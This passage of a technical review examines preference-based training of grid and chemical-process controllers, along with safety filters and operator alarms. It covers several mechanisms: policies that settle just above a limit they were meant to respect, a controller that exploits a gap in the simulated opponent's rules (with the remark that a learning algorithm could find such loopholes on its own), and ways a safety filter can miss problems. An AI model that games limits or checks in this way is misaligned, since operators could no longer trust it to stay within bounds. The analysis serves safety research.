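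Pooled comparisons also hide how strongly people feel. A group that is indifferent between two plans and a group split evenly between strong supporters and strong opponents both produce a 50% share. Halpern and colleagues measure the harm as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the trained policy delivers. For Bradley–Terry pooling, this ratio grows at least linearly, and possibly quadratically, with how sharply people's choices follow their preferences. It grows because people who always pick the option they prefer show which one they prefer but almost nothing about how much they prefer it.

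An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback skips the reward model and looks for a policy that does at least as well as any rival in head-to-head comparisons. It achieves the best possible worst-case ratio when each person supplies a single comparison. When majorities form a cycle, with plan A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, it chooses among the plans at random. Operators would then see different advice on identical days, which would be hard to explain.

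Most of this theory assumes thousands of anonymous labellers who each answer once. Control rooms are easier because a few dozen operators can each label hundreds of pairs, and under mild conditions two comparisons per person are enough to show how preferences differ across a group. Engineers could fit a separate reward model for each operator and check where the models differ before combining them.

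Examining disagreements between operators matters because they may be about facts as well as priorities. Suppose that one of twelve operators rejects a switching action because she knows that the coupler tends to jam. The other eleven labels favour the action, so the fitted gap in its favour is $\ln 11$, or about 2.4, and the pipeline treats her warning as noise. If someone had asked her why, as Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues asked the operators in their study, her answer could have become a constraint.

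## Simulations: controllers trained on expert feedback

There appears to be no published trial in which a controller learned from grid operators' comparisons of segments of operation, even in a simulator. The closest experiment involves one process expert and a simulated penicillin reactor. In grid studies, researchers have replaced the operator with a language model, a power-flow simulator or a list of numerical weights, and in one case a human expert corrected the language model. All the results come from simulation.

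### One expert and a penicillin reactor

*Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback* (Gerold, Brandner and Lucia, 2026) studies a batch reactor in which microorganisms consume a substrate and produce penicillin. The policy controls only the feed rate of fresh substrate. Its inputs are the concentrations of microorganisms (the biomass), substrate and penicillin, and the liquid volume. The goal is to make as much penicillin as possible in a fixed time while keeping the biomass at or below 3.7 mol per litre, because a denser culture could run short of oxygen. Feeding faster doesn't always help, because too much substrate slows growth.

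Model predictive control, an established method, already handles this reactor well. It uses the equations of the process to plan 20 minutes ahead and replans at every step. On large systems this takes too much computation, so engineers sometimes train a neural network to imitate the planner. Gerold and colleagues deliberately built a mediocre imitator and asked how much of the lost performance human feedback could recover.

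They cut 350 ten-minute segments from runs of the planner and the imitator, and a process expert compared randomly chosen pairs. The final dataset held 2,133 comparisons, but the expert did not make all of them. The researchers watched how the expert chose, turned the habits into rules, and let software apply them:

- A segment that exceeds the biomass limit loses to one that doesn't. If both exceed it, they tie.
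- A substrate concentration of 1 mol per litre or more counts against a segment.
- A segment wins if it starts with more penicillin than the other one ends with.

The expert judged the remaining pairs. The main trade-off was between more penicillin now and more biomass, which would make penicillin faster later. Gerold and colleagues do not report how many comparisons the rules settled.

Software therefore labeled the limit without mistakes, using a rule that anyone could have written into a reward. The experiment is a fair test of whether the preference pipeline can pass on a known limit, but it offers much less evidence that people can supply an unknown one, which a grid controller would need from operators.

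The researchers trained policies on three rewards. The preference reward is the average of three neural networks fitted to the comparisons. The hand-written reward is the penicillin concentration, minus a penalty for abrupt changes in the feed, minus 20 times any excess over the biomass limit. The hybrid adds the two ideas together,

$$r_{\text{hybrid}} = r_{\text{hand-written}} + r_{\text{learned}},$$

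and fits the learned part so that the sum reproduces the comparisons. The network then has to learn only what the formula leaves out.

For each reward, they trained 25 policies, all starting from the imitator, and reported the best three. The test covered 150 one-minute steps from each of 100 starting conditions, or 15,000 steps in total. The return is the hand-written reward summed over a run, excluding the penalty for violations. The table includes later runs with other segment lengths and with direct preference optimisation, which uses no reward model.

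| Controller | Average return | Steps in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 116.2 | 0 |
| Imitator, before further training | 96.4 | 3 |
| Hand-written reward | 108.9, 105.8, 104.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Hybrid reward | 110.1, 104.3, 100.9 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Preference reward, 10-minute segments | 106.8, 106.5, 103.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Preference reward, 5-minute segments | 101.7, 99.2, 94.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
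| Preference reward, 20-minute segments | 101.4, 109.2, 111.5 | 0, 171, 283 |
| Preference reward, mixed lengths | 108.4, 108.3, 108.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 112.2, 111.3, 109.7 | 1,857, 4,376, 1,575 |

With ten-minute segments, the best policy under each reward closed between 53% and 69% of the gap between the imitator and the planner, and none exceeded the limit. The hybrid reward produced the best single policy, but its top three average 105.1, slightly below 105.6 for the preference reward and 106.3 for the hand-written reward. Because the hybrid's lead depends on one policy out of 25, I would not rank the three rewards on this evidence.

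The return, as a measure, also favors the hand-written reward because it is the same formula without the penalty. A grid would have no such measure for the things operators care about but nobody has quantified, so someone would have to choose among the 25 policies another way, perhaps by showing operators how each one behaves.

The labels did correct one omission in the hand-written reward, which ignores substrate. Some policies got stuck feeding far too much of it. Gerold and colleagues added segments from those policies to the comparisons, and both the preference and the hybrid reward then gave high substrate concentrations a low score. They could check this by plotting the learned scores against two of the network's six inputs at a time. A grid model may have thousands of inputs, so engineers could inspect only a tiny part of it this way.

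A hybrid reward is still the natural design for a grid, with a formula that penalizes violations of known limits and a term learned from operators' comparisons that covers the rest. However, the learned term can outweigh the penalty in states that the comparisons missed, so the controller still needs a safety filter.

### Why long segments blur a limit

The plots showed that the preference reward did not drop clearly at the limit of 3.7 mol per litre, which is a weakness even though its best policies never exceeded that limit. This happened because each label applies to a whole segment, while the reward model has to score every step in it.

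Suppose a ten-minute segment spends eight minutes just below the limit and two minutes above it, and loses to a segment that stays well below. To fit that label, the model might need to score the losing segment 10 points lower in total. It can take 5 points from each of the two bad minutes, or 1 point from each of the ten. Both fit the comparison equally well, but the second wrongly penalises the eight minutes just below the limit, where production is best. If the same run is cut into five-minute segments, the first contains only permitted operation, so it isn't penalised for the violation.

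The tie rule discards more information as segments get longer. A segment barely over the limit for one minute ties with one far over it for ten. If each minute had an independent 5% chance of a violation, both segments would contain a violation in 5% of five-minute pairs, 16% of ten-minute pairs and 41% of twenty-minute pairs. Real violations cluster, so the true figures would differ, but longer segments would still produce more of these ties.

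Gerold and colleagues tested this by building new datasets of the same size from five-minute and twenty-minute segments. With five-minute segments, the learned score fell steeply just before the limit, and no policy violated the limit. But returns were poor, and one of the three best policies did worse than the imitator it started from. Five minutes is too short to show that extra biomass improves returns later.

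With twenty-minute segments, the expert could see how steeply the penicillin curve was rising and often chose the segment with more biomass. The reward model then gave biomass more weight than penicillin. Two of the three best policies broke the limit in 171 and 283 steps (1.1% and 1.9% of the total), and the average violation was about 1% of the limit. A dataset drawn equally from all three segment lengths gave the most consistent results, with no violations and three returns within 0.2 points of one another.

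The expert's answers thus implied different goals depending on how much of the future each segment showed. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a single underlying score, so segment length affects what the policy learns.

On a grid, the range of useful segment lengths is much wider. A five-minute segment can locate an overload, but the harm from switching back and forth, or from being unprepared for the evening peak, appears only over hours. Mixing lengths needs no extra comparisons, but the reactor experiment covers a fourfold range, and five minutes to twelve hours is a 144-fold range. Breaches of the N-1 rule are even harder to judge, because operators would need to see the simulated result of each possible failure.

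### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the policy from the comparisons themselves. In the version that Gerold and colleagues used, software measures the distance $d$ between the actions the policy would take and the actions recorded in each segment. Training then increases

$$\frac{e^{-d(\pi, A)}}{e^{-d(\pi, A)} + e^{-\lambda d(\pi, B)}},$$

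where $\pi$ is the policy, $A$ the preferred segment and $B$ the rejected one. The policy moves towards the actions in $A$ and away from those in $B$. The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, makes it costly to drift away from both at once.

This method used the same ten-minute comparisons as the preference reward and reached the highest return of any trained policy, 112.2, but its three best policies exceeded the biomass limit in 10% to 29% of all steps. The excess was small, averaging at most 0.6% of the limit. The reactor is most productive right next to the limit, so a policy that copies good actions with a slight error can settle just above it and stay there. Since the return leaves out the penalty for violations, some of the method's lead may come from operating above the limit.

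The least-cost dispatch of a grid also often loads a bottleneck right up to its rating, so a small error could become a small but lasting overload. Engineers could train against a slightly lower limit, but to set it they would need to know the largest excess as well as the average, and Gerold and colleagues report only the average.

Model predictive control beat every trained policy, with a return of 116.2 and no violations. Preference learning brought no improvement for a goal that engineers can write down, on a system they can model and compute quickly enough. It might help grids with goals that existing optimisers leave out, but the reactor experiment did not measure any of those.

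### Language models as stand-ins for operators

*LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration* (Tu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on a power grid. The task was optimal power flow, which means setting the generators to meet demand at the lowest cost within the grid's limits. The policy chose each generator's output and voltage once an hour over a simulated day, on standard test grids with 30 and 118 nodes.

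The first policy learned from a conventional reward that combined generation cost with penalties for overloaded lines, voltages out of range, generators changing output too fast, and generators exceeding their limits on reactive power, which supports voltage but delivers no energy.

For the second policy, a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, added a score of its own. At fixed intervals during training it received the state of the grid, the action and the outcome, together with operating requirements in plain words, and it returned a rating. That rating stayed in force until the next one. The training reward became

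$$r_t = \beta\, r_t^{\text{physics}} + \alpha\, \Phi_t,$$

with $\Phi_t$ as the rating and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as fixed weights.

The third policy added a human expert. The software triggered a review when violations were severe or repeated, ratings stayed low, or a rating did not match the physical outcome. The expert could change the rating or rewrite the instructions for later ratings. The feedback consists of ratings and corrections rather than comparisons, so the method does not use a Bradley–Terry model.

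| Policy | Cost, 30 nodes | Violation rate, 30 nodes | Cost, 118 nodes | Violation rate, 118 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics reward only | 577 | 7.41% | 212,000 | 9.61% |
| With language model | 555 | 4.26% | 142,000 | 9.33% |
| With language model and expert | 613 | 2.53% | 178,000 | 8.29% |

On the small grid, the language model reduced both cost and violations. Adding the expert's corrections cut violations by a further 41% but raised the cost by 10%. On the larger grid, the language model lowered the cost by a third but changed the violation rate by only 0.28 percentage points, against a standard deviation of more than one point. The expert's corrections lowered the violation rate by another percentage point and raised the cost by 25%, though it stayed below the cost of the first policy.

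Even the best of these policies is far from usable. The violation rate is the share of all limits that the grid breaks in an hour. The 118-node grid has 186 lines and 54 generators, so a rate of 8.29% means about 34 broken limits in an average hour. On the 30-node grid, a rate of 2.53% means about two. The test also covers only the intact grid and does not check the N-1 rule.

The statistical evidence is also thin. Tu and colleagues trained with a single random seed and tested on ten days. Reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from different seeds. In the reactor experiment, the best three of 25 hybrid policies differed by 9 points of return. Tu and colleagues do not describe the expert or give the number of corrections, so readers cannot tell how much expert time the improvement took. They used a conventional solver to generate training states but did not report the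 solver's cost and violations alongside those of the policies.

It is also unclear whether the expert contributed knowledge or only strictness. The third policy costs more and violates less than the second, but a larger penalty in the original reward might have had the same effect without an expert. A policy with retuned penalties would have been the right comparison. The four violations in the test were already part of the physics reward. Tu and colleagues set out to teach requirements that are hard to express as numbers, but did not measure whether the policies followed them.

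The training record shows how a language model can fail as a judge. When the grid was in severe violation, the model sometimes underestimated how bad the situation was, and the violation rate rose again after earlier improvement. Theory suggests that wrong scores do the most harm in such states. With expert corrections, the violation rate was lower and smoother later in training.

The software could detect these errors because it could compare the rating with measured violations. This comparison would not reveal an error in judging an unmeasured requirement, so the expert might never see it. The expert also read a language model's summary of recent training, and an omission there could hide a problem from the review.

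A language model is inexpensive, available at any hour and able to apply written instructions thousands of times, so it is a reasonable aid for requirements that operators can put into words. But somebody has to supply it with local knowledge, such as the fact that a particular coupler tends to jam, and that knowledge is a large part of the reason for asking operators.

### Preferences that come from software

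In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu had a language model propose the switching itself. They studied power shutoffs, in which utilities disconnect lines in extreme weather to avoid starting wildfires. Operators may then disconnect a few more lines to relieve the rest of the grid. Chehade and Zhu first trained a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, to imitate an optimiser, using 200 simulated shutoffs on the 118-node grid. The optimiser used simplified physics that ignored voltage, so they then trained the model on 440 preference pairs to correct for this.

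Those preferences came from a simulator, with no operator involved. For each shutoff, the language model proposed several plans, a full power-flow calculation gave the voltages, and the plan with voltages closer to nominal counted as better.

Before any training, the power-flow calculation failed for half of the language model's plans. Training the model to imitate the optimiser cut the failure rate to 6.7%, and the preference stage did not change it. A small conventional neural network trained on the same imitation data reached 3.3%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 shutoffs, so the gap between 6.7% and 3.3% would be one shutoff. The preference stage did improve the typical voltage in the cases that all three trained models solved.

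The experiment shows that a few hundred clean comparisons can shift a switching policy in the intended direction. At two minutes per pair, 440 comparisons would take one person about 15 hours, which a system operator could spare. But people, unlike the simulator, don't always give the same answer to the same question. The simulator also calculated an exact voltage penalty for every plan, though converting the penalties into comparisons discarded the sizes of the differences. With real operators, there would be no such score to check the result against.

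Another study simulated the person. Liang, de Nijs and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, trained a policy to switch a home's heating or cooling on and off in response to electricity prices and occupants' overrides. The records of when people were at home came from a real household, but the overrides came from a formula. If the policy's choice conflicted with comfort while someone was at home, the chance of an override at temperature $T$ was

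$$p = \min\left\{\left(\frac{T - 22}{3}\right)^2,\ p_{\max}\right\}.$$

With $p_{\max} = 1$, the simulated occupants had a 25% chance of overriding the policy when the temperature was 1.5 °C from their preferred 22 °C, and always overrode it when the difference was 3 °C or more. The reward subtracted the cost of energy and a penalty for overrides, with recent ones counting more. It also included a small bonus whenever occupants were home and didn't override the policy.

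On seven test days, the learned policy left the temperature outside the comfort range for 10.24% of the time that people were at home. The figure was 3.13% for a simple rule that ran the system whenever anyone was home, and 0% for an optimiser with perfect forecasts. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned policy, because its average includes settings in which the designers gave comfort very little weight, and it could save energy that the simple rule used.

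In the test most relevant to control rooms, Liang and colleagues made occupants less responsive by lowering $p_{\max}$ step by step from 1 to 0.5, so that they often put up with discomfort. The policy's total cost fell slightly because fewer overrides counted as less discomfort, even though the rooms had not become more comfortable.

Grid operators' silence would be just as ambiguous, especially during an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. A reward that treats silence as approval would score the policy highest in the hours when it most needed correction. Engineers could leave those hours out of the training data, or ask operators afterwards which proposals they had considered.

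### Projects that involve system operators

AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, might produce a grid controller that uses operators' preferences. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, and its partners include RTE and TenneT. The project's report for the year to September 2025, in *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, mentions an agent for "preference-based decision-making". It also mentions inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's recorded behaviour. The report gives no results from operators' feedback for either.

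*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learned from software. For each congested state, a program simulates possible topology actions and records how well each relieves the congestion. A neural network then learns to reproduce the full range of results instead of only the single best action. It performed 17% better than the program, which always takes the action that looks best at that moment. This is encouraging for training on operators' past switching, because it shows that an imitator can outperform what it imitates. However, an operator's record contains only the action taken, so it lacks the results for alternative actions that the program gets from the simulator.

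In other parts of the project, a "preference" is a set of weights. AI4REALNET's *MORL Extension of PPO for L2RPN (Grid2Op)* is a software package for training grid policies on several objectives, such as keeping the grid running, carbon emissions and simplicity. In its "preference-conditioned" mode, someone enters the weights in a settings file. A second mode ignores the other objectives until the policy keeps the grid running well enough. Theorists have proposed a similar rule for security and cost, lexicographic priority with some slack.

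*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid choosing weights in advance. The researchers, some of whom work at TenneT and the German system operator 50Hertz, trained a series of policies with different weights on line loading, distance from the standard topology and frequency of switching. After each policy, an algorithm picked the next weights, choosing those expected to improve the set most. Operators would then choose among the finished policies by looking at how each one behaves.

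This method requires far less work from operators than labelling segments does. Picking the best of ten policies takes nine comparisons, and each would show results from whole weeks of operation. The method can only offer trade-offs between quantities that somebody has already defined, so it leaves out staff availability and other unquantified constraints.

The test was small, on a five-node grid with 16 week-long scenarios for training and two for testing. When an adversary disconnected lines, the selected policies were 30% more successful at preventing grid failure than a policy trained on line loading alone. An algorithm selected the policy that kept the grid running longest, so the experiment did not show whether operators could choose well or would agree with one another.

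The project's work on inverse reinforcement learning has so far produced general theory. CORDIS lists two such papers from 2024, on imperfect experts and on large state spaces, but no controller trained on operators' preferences. In 2025, Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote that methods for operators and software to learn from each other still needed to be developed. By February 2026, the components that the project's coordinator presented in *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) included a "co-learning" agent, and integration on a virtual machine at RTE was planned for that April. An open-source project continues this work. Its LF Energy page, *AINETUS*, lists the project at the "sandbox" stage and describes a wide gap between what AI can offer and what operators can rely on in practice.

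At least one training effort outside the project has used real operators' decisions. La Javaness' *The Evolution of Grid Operations* describes the company's entry in a 2023 challenge run by RTE and the Île-de-France region. The entry used imitation learning on expert operators' decisions. These decisions are demonstrations, so they lack the rejected alternatives that a preference dataset needs.

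## Simulations: learned grid controllers and hard limits

A controller trained on operators' preferences would share the general weaknesses of learned grid control, which appear even when the reward is well defined. Researchers have measured these weaknesses mainly in Grid2Op, RTE's simulator, and in the contests built on it. The results are evidence of how well any learned policy can keep a grid within its limits.

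### The simulator and its contests

A Grid2Op scenario specifies demand and planned generation for a week or a month. At each five-minute step, the controller may take a topology action or change generation, and the software solves the power-flow equations to find the new state. Its rules imitate practical limits. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes those used in the 2021 contest. A controller could reconfigure one substation per step and had to wait 15 minutes before acting on the same equipment again. A line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically, which could overload neighbouring lines. The scenario ended early if any customers lost supply.

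A program called the opponent also disconnects lines without warning. In 2021 it disconnected one line from a set of ten about once a day, for two to eight hours, and was more likely to disconnect heavily loaded lines.

RTE launched the competition series Learning to Run a Power Network in 2019 on a grid with 14 substations. Later editions used part or all of a 118-node grid. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports that the first winner relied on reinforcement learning and imitation, while the 2022 winner adapted AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. Several high-placed entries used hand-written rules and no reinforcement learning.

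The 2022 contest gave 0 points for doing nothing, 80 for completing every scenario, and 100 for completing them all with the lowest energy losses and operating costs. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* reports tests in which several established controllers averaged between 37 and 42 on this scale.

### Current results

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard set of tasks built with RTE, 50Hertz and the British system operator. It measures the share of a month for which a policy keeps the grid running. The table gives results for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, choosing among 50 topology actions. In the last two columns, a rule taken from operators' practice replaces the policy whenever all lines are below 95% of their limits.

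| Grid | PPO alone | PPO, otherwise do nothing | PPO, otherwise restore the original topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, opponent and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Even the best result on a larger grid amounts to about nine days in a month. Marchesini and colleagues stopped training after 48 hours, so longer runs might do better. The two rules helped on every grid, and engineers could write them without collecting any comparisons.

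Training with explicit constraints did not solve the problem. The usual method subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward and adjusts the penalty's weight according to how far violations exceed a threshold. On the 14-substation grid, policies trained this way controlled the grid poorly and overloaded lines more severely than policies trained without constraints. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the learning problem too hard. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini followed up on a six-substation grid in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*. They restarted some training episodes from states in which the policy had acted unsafely, which reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

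Grid controllers that look ahead do better than those that only react. When a line passes 98% of its limit, Zetto and colleagues' August 2026 controller runs up to 250 simulations of topology action sequences per decision. It takes the action that keeps the grid running longest in simulation, and a neural network trains on these choices. On the 14-substation grid, the controller survived 98.43% of a 28-day scenario on average, compared with 91.80% for the best version of PPO and 10.5% for doing nothing. The figures for both learned controllers average the peak results of four training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

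The 98.43% result used a reward of 1 for every step the grid stayed up and 0 for failure. A composite reward that also counted overloads, costs and distance from the standard topology reached only 56%. This is a bad sign for preference learning, because a reward model fitted to operators' comparisons would also combine many considerations. However, the experiment tested only one set of weights for the composite reward, on a small grid.

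*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller without any learned policy that did well on the full 118-node grid in AI4REALNET's 2026 contest. When congestion threatens, the controller gathers candidate actions from a library of 907 substation configurations, a shortlist of lines to open, and optimisers that set generation and storage. It simulates each candidate ten minutes ahead and picks the one with the lowest cost. In November 2026 the researchers reported that it had completed 189 of 208 week-long test scenarios and made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds.

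A learned network that proposed extra actions brought no detectable gain, a learned ranking at best matched the hand-written one, and a policy that chose actions directly got worse with training. These findings cover only the models tested, but they suggest that the hand-written ranking would be hard for any policy trained on preferences to beat.

### How learned policies fail

Maintenance and faults keep changing a grid's layout, so a policy will encounter layouts it was not trained on. de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, trained networks to imitate expert software on the 14-substation grid with certain lines out of service, then tested them with other lines out. A standard neural network chose the same action as the software in 76.6% of cases under familiar outages and 34.7% under unfamiliar ones. The rate for a graph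 neural network, which follows the grid's connections, fell only from 78.5% to 65.1%.

The drop in accuracy did not cause a matching rise in blackouts. The standard network still completed 83.7% of days under unfamiliar outages, compared with 86.3% under familiar ones, probably because more than one action often works. A reward model could lose accuracy in the same way if operators had labelled segments from only a few layouts.

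Faulty measurements can also mislead a policy. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) altered the readings a trained controller received but left the simulated grid unchanged. With a 20% chance of a new random error at each step, the controller survived about 95% as long as usual. When a second learning program chose the errors to do the most damage, survival fell below 30%. Some of those errors set readings to zero or to very large numbers, which a control room's data checks might catch.

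The opponent's line cuts also test less than the N-1 rule, which covers the loss of any single component, because the opponent in the 2026 contest could cut only 22 of the grid's 186 lines. The opponent also never started an outage in a region where one of its target lines was already disconnected. Krame Kadurha and colleagues deliberately exploited this by having their controller keep one target line disconnected in each of the three regions. Over 764 scenarios, this reduced outages from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed scenarios from 679 to 706.

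Real storms don't follow this rule, and the open lines would have been useful spare capacity. The researchers designed this trick, but a learning algorithm could find the same loophole on its own. Preference feedback might help, since an operator comparing segments would probably object to three lines standing idle for no apparent reason.

The simulator has other gaps. Marchesini and colleagues note that its demand and generation data are synthetic and that real transmission grids can have thousands of nodes. Real substations also do not allow every connection to every busbar. Survival in Grid2Op is therefore useful for comparing controllers, but not for predicting how often one would cause a blackout on a live grid.

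### How a safety filter works

Training does not reliably keep a policy within limits, so a separate check has to enforce them. A simple safety filter does this in four steps.

1. The policy proposes an action, such as opening a line.
2. The filter simulates that action from the current state of the grid, usually one step ahead.
3. It checks the predicted flows against the line limits. If $\hat\rho_\ell$ is the predicted flow on line $\ell$ divided by its limit, the action passes when

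$$\max_\ell \hat\rho_\ell \le \rho_{\max}.$$

4. An action that passes goes to the equipment. Otherwise the filter substitutes a fallback, often doing nothing.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested this design with a one-step simulation, a $\rho_{\max}$ of 0.98 and doing nothing as the fallback. The controller could either do nothing or disconnect a single line. The full system put the filter beneath a hierarchical policy, which picks broad topology goals and leaves a lower layer to carry them out. All training took place on the 14-substation grid. Scenarios lasted at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours, and the table shows averages.

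| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal conditions | Plain policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | not reported |
| | Plain policy with filter | 187.6 | 0.89 | not reported |
| | Random actions with filter | 102.1 | 0.96 | not reported |
| Small grid, forced outages | Plain policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Plain policy with filter | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
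| | Hierarchical policy with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Plain policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Filter without hierarchical policy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical policy without filter | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Hierarchical policy with filter | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

In 20 scenarios with forced outages, the filter tripled the plain policy's survival. The hierarchical policy with the filter survived to the end, but the filter blocked only one of its actions in every four scenarios, so most of that further gain probably came from the policy. Malik does not report how the hierarchical policy did in these scenarios without the filter, and gives no measure of spread. On the larger grid, every version survived all 200 steps, including the plain policy with no filter, so that test cannot show whether filtering prevents blackouts.

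The filtered plain policy's peak loading averaged 1.14, well above the limit the filter was meant to enforce. An outage can overload a line before the controller acts, and the line stays overloaded if the controller does nothing.

The choice of fallback made a large difference in de Jong and colleagues' results. Their filter also replaced the controller's action with doing nothing when the simulation predicted an overload. For the standard network, this cut the share of failed days from 3.7% to 1.1% with all lines in service, but only from 16.3% to 12.1% under unfamiliar outages. When the controller instead searched for the best available action once a line exceeded its limit, the share of failed days under unfamiliar outages fell to 6.8%.

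A simulated check can also make a poor source of proposals useful. One of the optimisers in Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller completed 70 of the 764 scenarios when acting alone, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing. Most of its failures came from generation changes that the plants could not carry out. The full controller simulates proposals before acting, and removing this optimiser from it reduced the number of completed scenarios from 706 to 631.

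### What a filter cannot catch

A filter is only as accurate as its model of the grid. These experiments used the same simulator to filter actions and to evaluate the results, but no model matches a live grid that closely. If a model underestimates flows by 5%, an action with a predicted loading of 0.97 produces a real loading of 1.02. False measurements could have a similar effect, because the filter's simulation would start from the wrong state.

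Slow drift can also pass the check. Suppose five switching actions each raise the highest loading by two percentage points, taking it from 88% to 98%. Each action passes, but together they use up the margin needed for the evening peak.

Line loadings do not show some margins. Krame Kadurha and colleagues compared completed scenarios with those that ended because generators could no longer adjust as required. At the end of the failed scenarios, generators could reduce output by a median of 79 MW, compared with 151 MW in completed ones, yet peak line loading was no higher. A simulation that looks further ahead catches some of these problems. Having their controller check 40 minutes ahead once a line is overloaded raised the number of completed scenarios from 688 to 706.

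A filter that checks only the intact grid also ignores the N-1 rule. On a 186-line grid, testing the loss of each line would take up to 186 more simulations for every candidate action. On the 14-substation grid, de Jong and colleagues' expert software took 0.68 seconds per decision when it checked only the current grid and 4.7 seconds when it checked every line loss. That is fast enough for decisions made every five minutes, but the time grows with the size of the grid.

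After a severe outage, every option, including doing nothing, may break a limit, and a pass-or-fail check can't rank them. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' 40-minute check instead ranks actions by how long the simulated grid survives. The controller may still find nothing that works, and an operator then needs to know early enough to step in.

### Warning the operator before failure

RTE's 2021 contest tested whether controllers could give that warning. Each entry had to run the grid and, if it was about to fail, raise an alarm naming one of three regions. Alarms counted for 30% of the total score and operating cost for 70%.

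An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. A later one would leave an operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too unspecific. The ideal lead time was 35 minutes. For an alarm $m$ minutes ahead, the scores that Marot and colleagues report fit the formula

$$100\,F\left[1-\left(\frac{35-m}{25}\right)^2\right],$$

where $F$ is 1 for the right region and about 0.67 for a wrong one. An alarm 20 minutes ahead that named the wrong region therefore earned about 43 points. Completing the scenario earned 100, and failing without a valid alarm cost 200.

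To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each entry an "attention budget" that represented the operator's limited time. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three.

The two best entries each completed 16 of the 24 week-long test scenarios. One gave a valid warning in five of its eight failures and the other in four. Judging by the scores, only one of those nine warnings named the right region. The entry with five valid warnings raised about 0.63 alarms per simulated day, or roughly 80 over the whole test. Some of the other alarms may have marked real trouble that the controller then resolved, but an operator would have had to look into all of them.

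In six of the seven failures without a valid warning, the last alarm came ten minutes before the failure, just too late to count. Often the opponent had cut a high-voltage line and the grid had collapsed quickly. In the seventh, the entry raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure and then ran out of budget.

The failures of better controllers may also be harder to predict, because these controllers resolve the obvious problems. Marot and colleagues tried a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios when the controller did nothing, but in only 10 when the controller searched for remedies. Adding simulated line losses to the rule raised these figures to 21 and 13.

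No operators took part, and each scenario ended when the controller failed, so the contest does not show whether an operator with 35 minutes' notice could have saved the grid.

### Limits first, preferences second

These results support the division of labour that theory suggested, in which the filter enforces the limits and operators' preferences choose only among the actions that pass:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s_t)} \hat Q(s_t, a).$$

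Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s_t)$ is the set of actions that pass the filter, and $\hat Q$ estimates the total future score that the reward model would give after each action. Suppose opening a coupler would bring the worst line to 93% of its limit, redispatch would bring it to 90% at a cost of €20,000, and disconnecting another line would push it to 103%. The filter removes the third option, and the choice between the first two depends on the operators' comparisons. An error in the reward model can lead to a poor choice, but not to one that the filter predicts will overload a line.

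The cost formula in Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller uses hand-set weights for curtailed renewable energy and redispatch. Engineers could instead fit these weights to operators' preference comparisons, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Operators would need to compare segments produced with the filter on. Under forced outages, Malik's filter blocked the plain policy's action in about 15% of steps, so the fallback, which no operator had chosen, often controlled the grid. When no action passes the filter, the controller should rank the options by simulated survival and alert an operator, because preferences learned from ordinary days give little guidance in that situation.

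To satisfy constraints that nobody has managed to write down, the controller would still depend on the reward model or on an operator who reviews each action before it reaches the grid.

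## Experiments: operators' expertise and consistency

A reward model reproduces its labellers' mistakes along with their knowledge. Engineers have nothing to check the labels against when a constraint is unwritten, so training on those labels makes sense only if operators judge such constraints well and would mostly give the same answer twice. Nobody appears to have measured how well or how consistently grid operators judge them. The closest experiments involve air traffic controllers, who also work under time pressure and usually have several safe ways to solve a problem.

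### When experience produces skill

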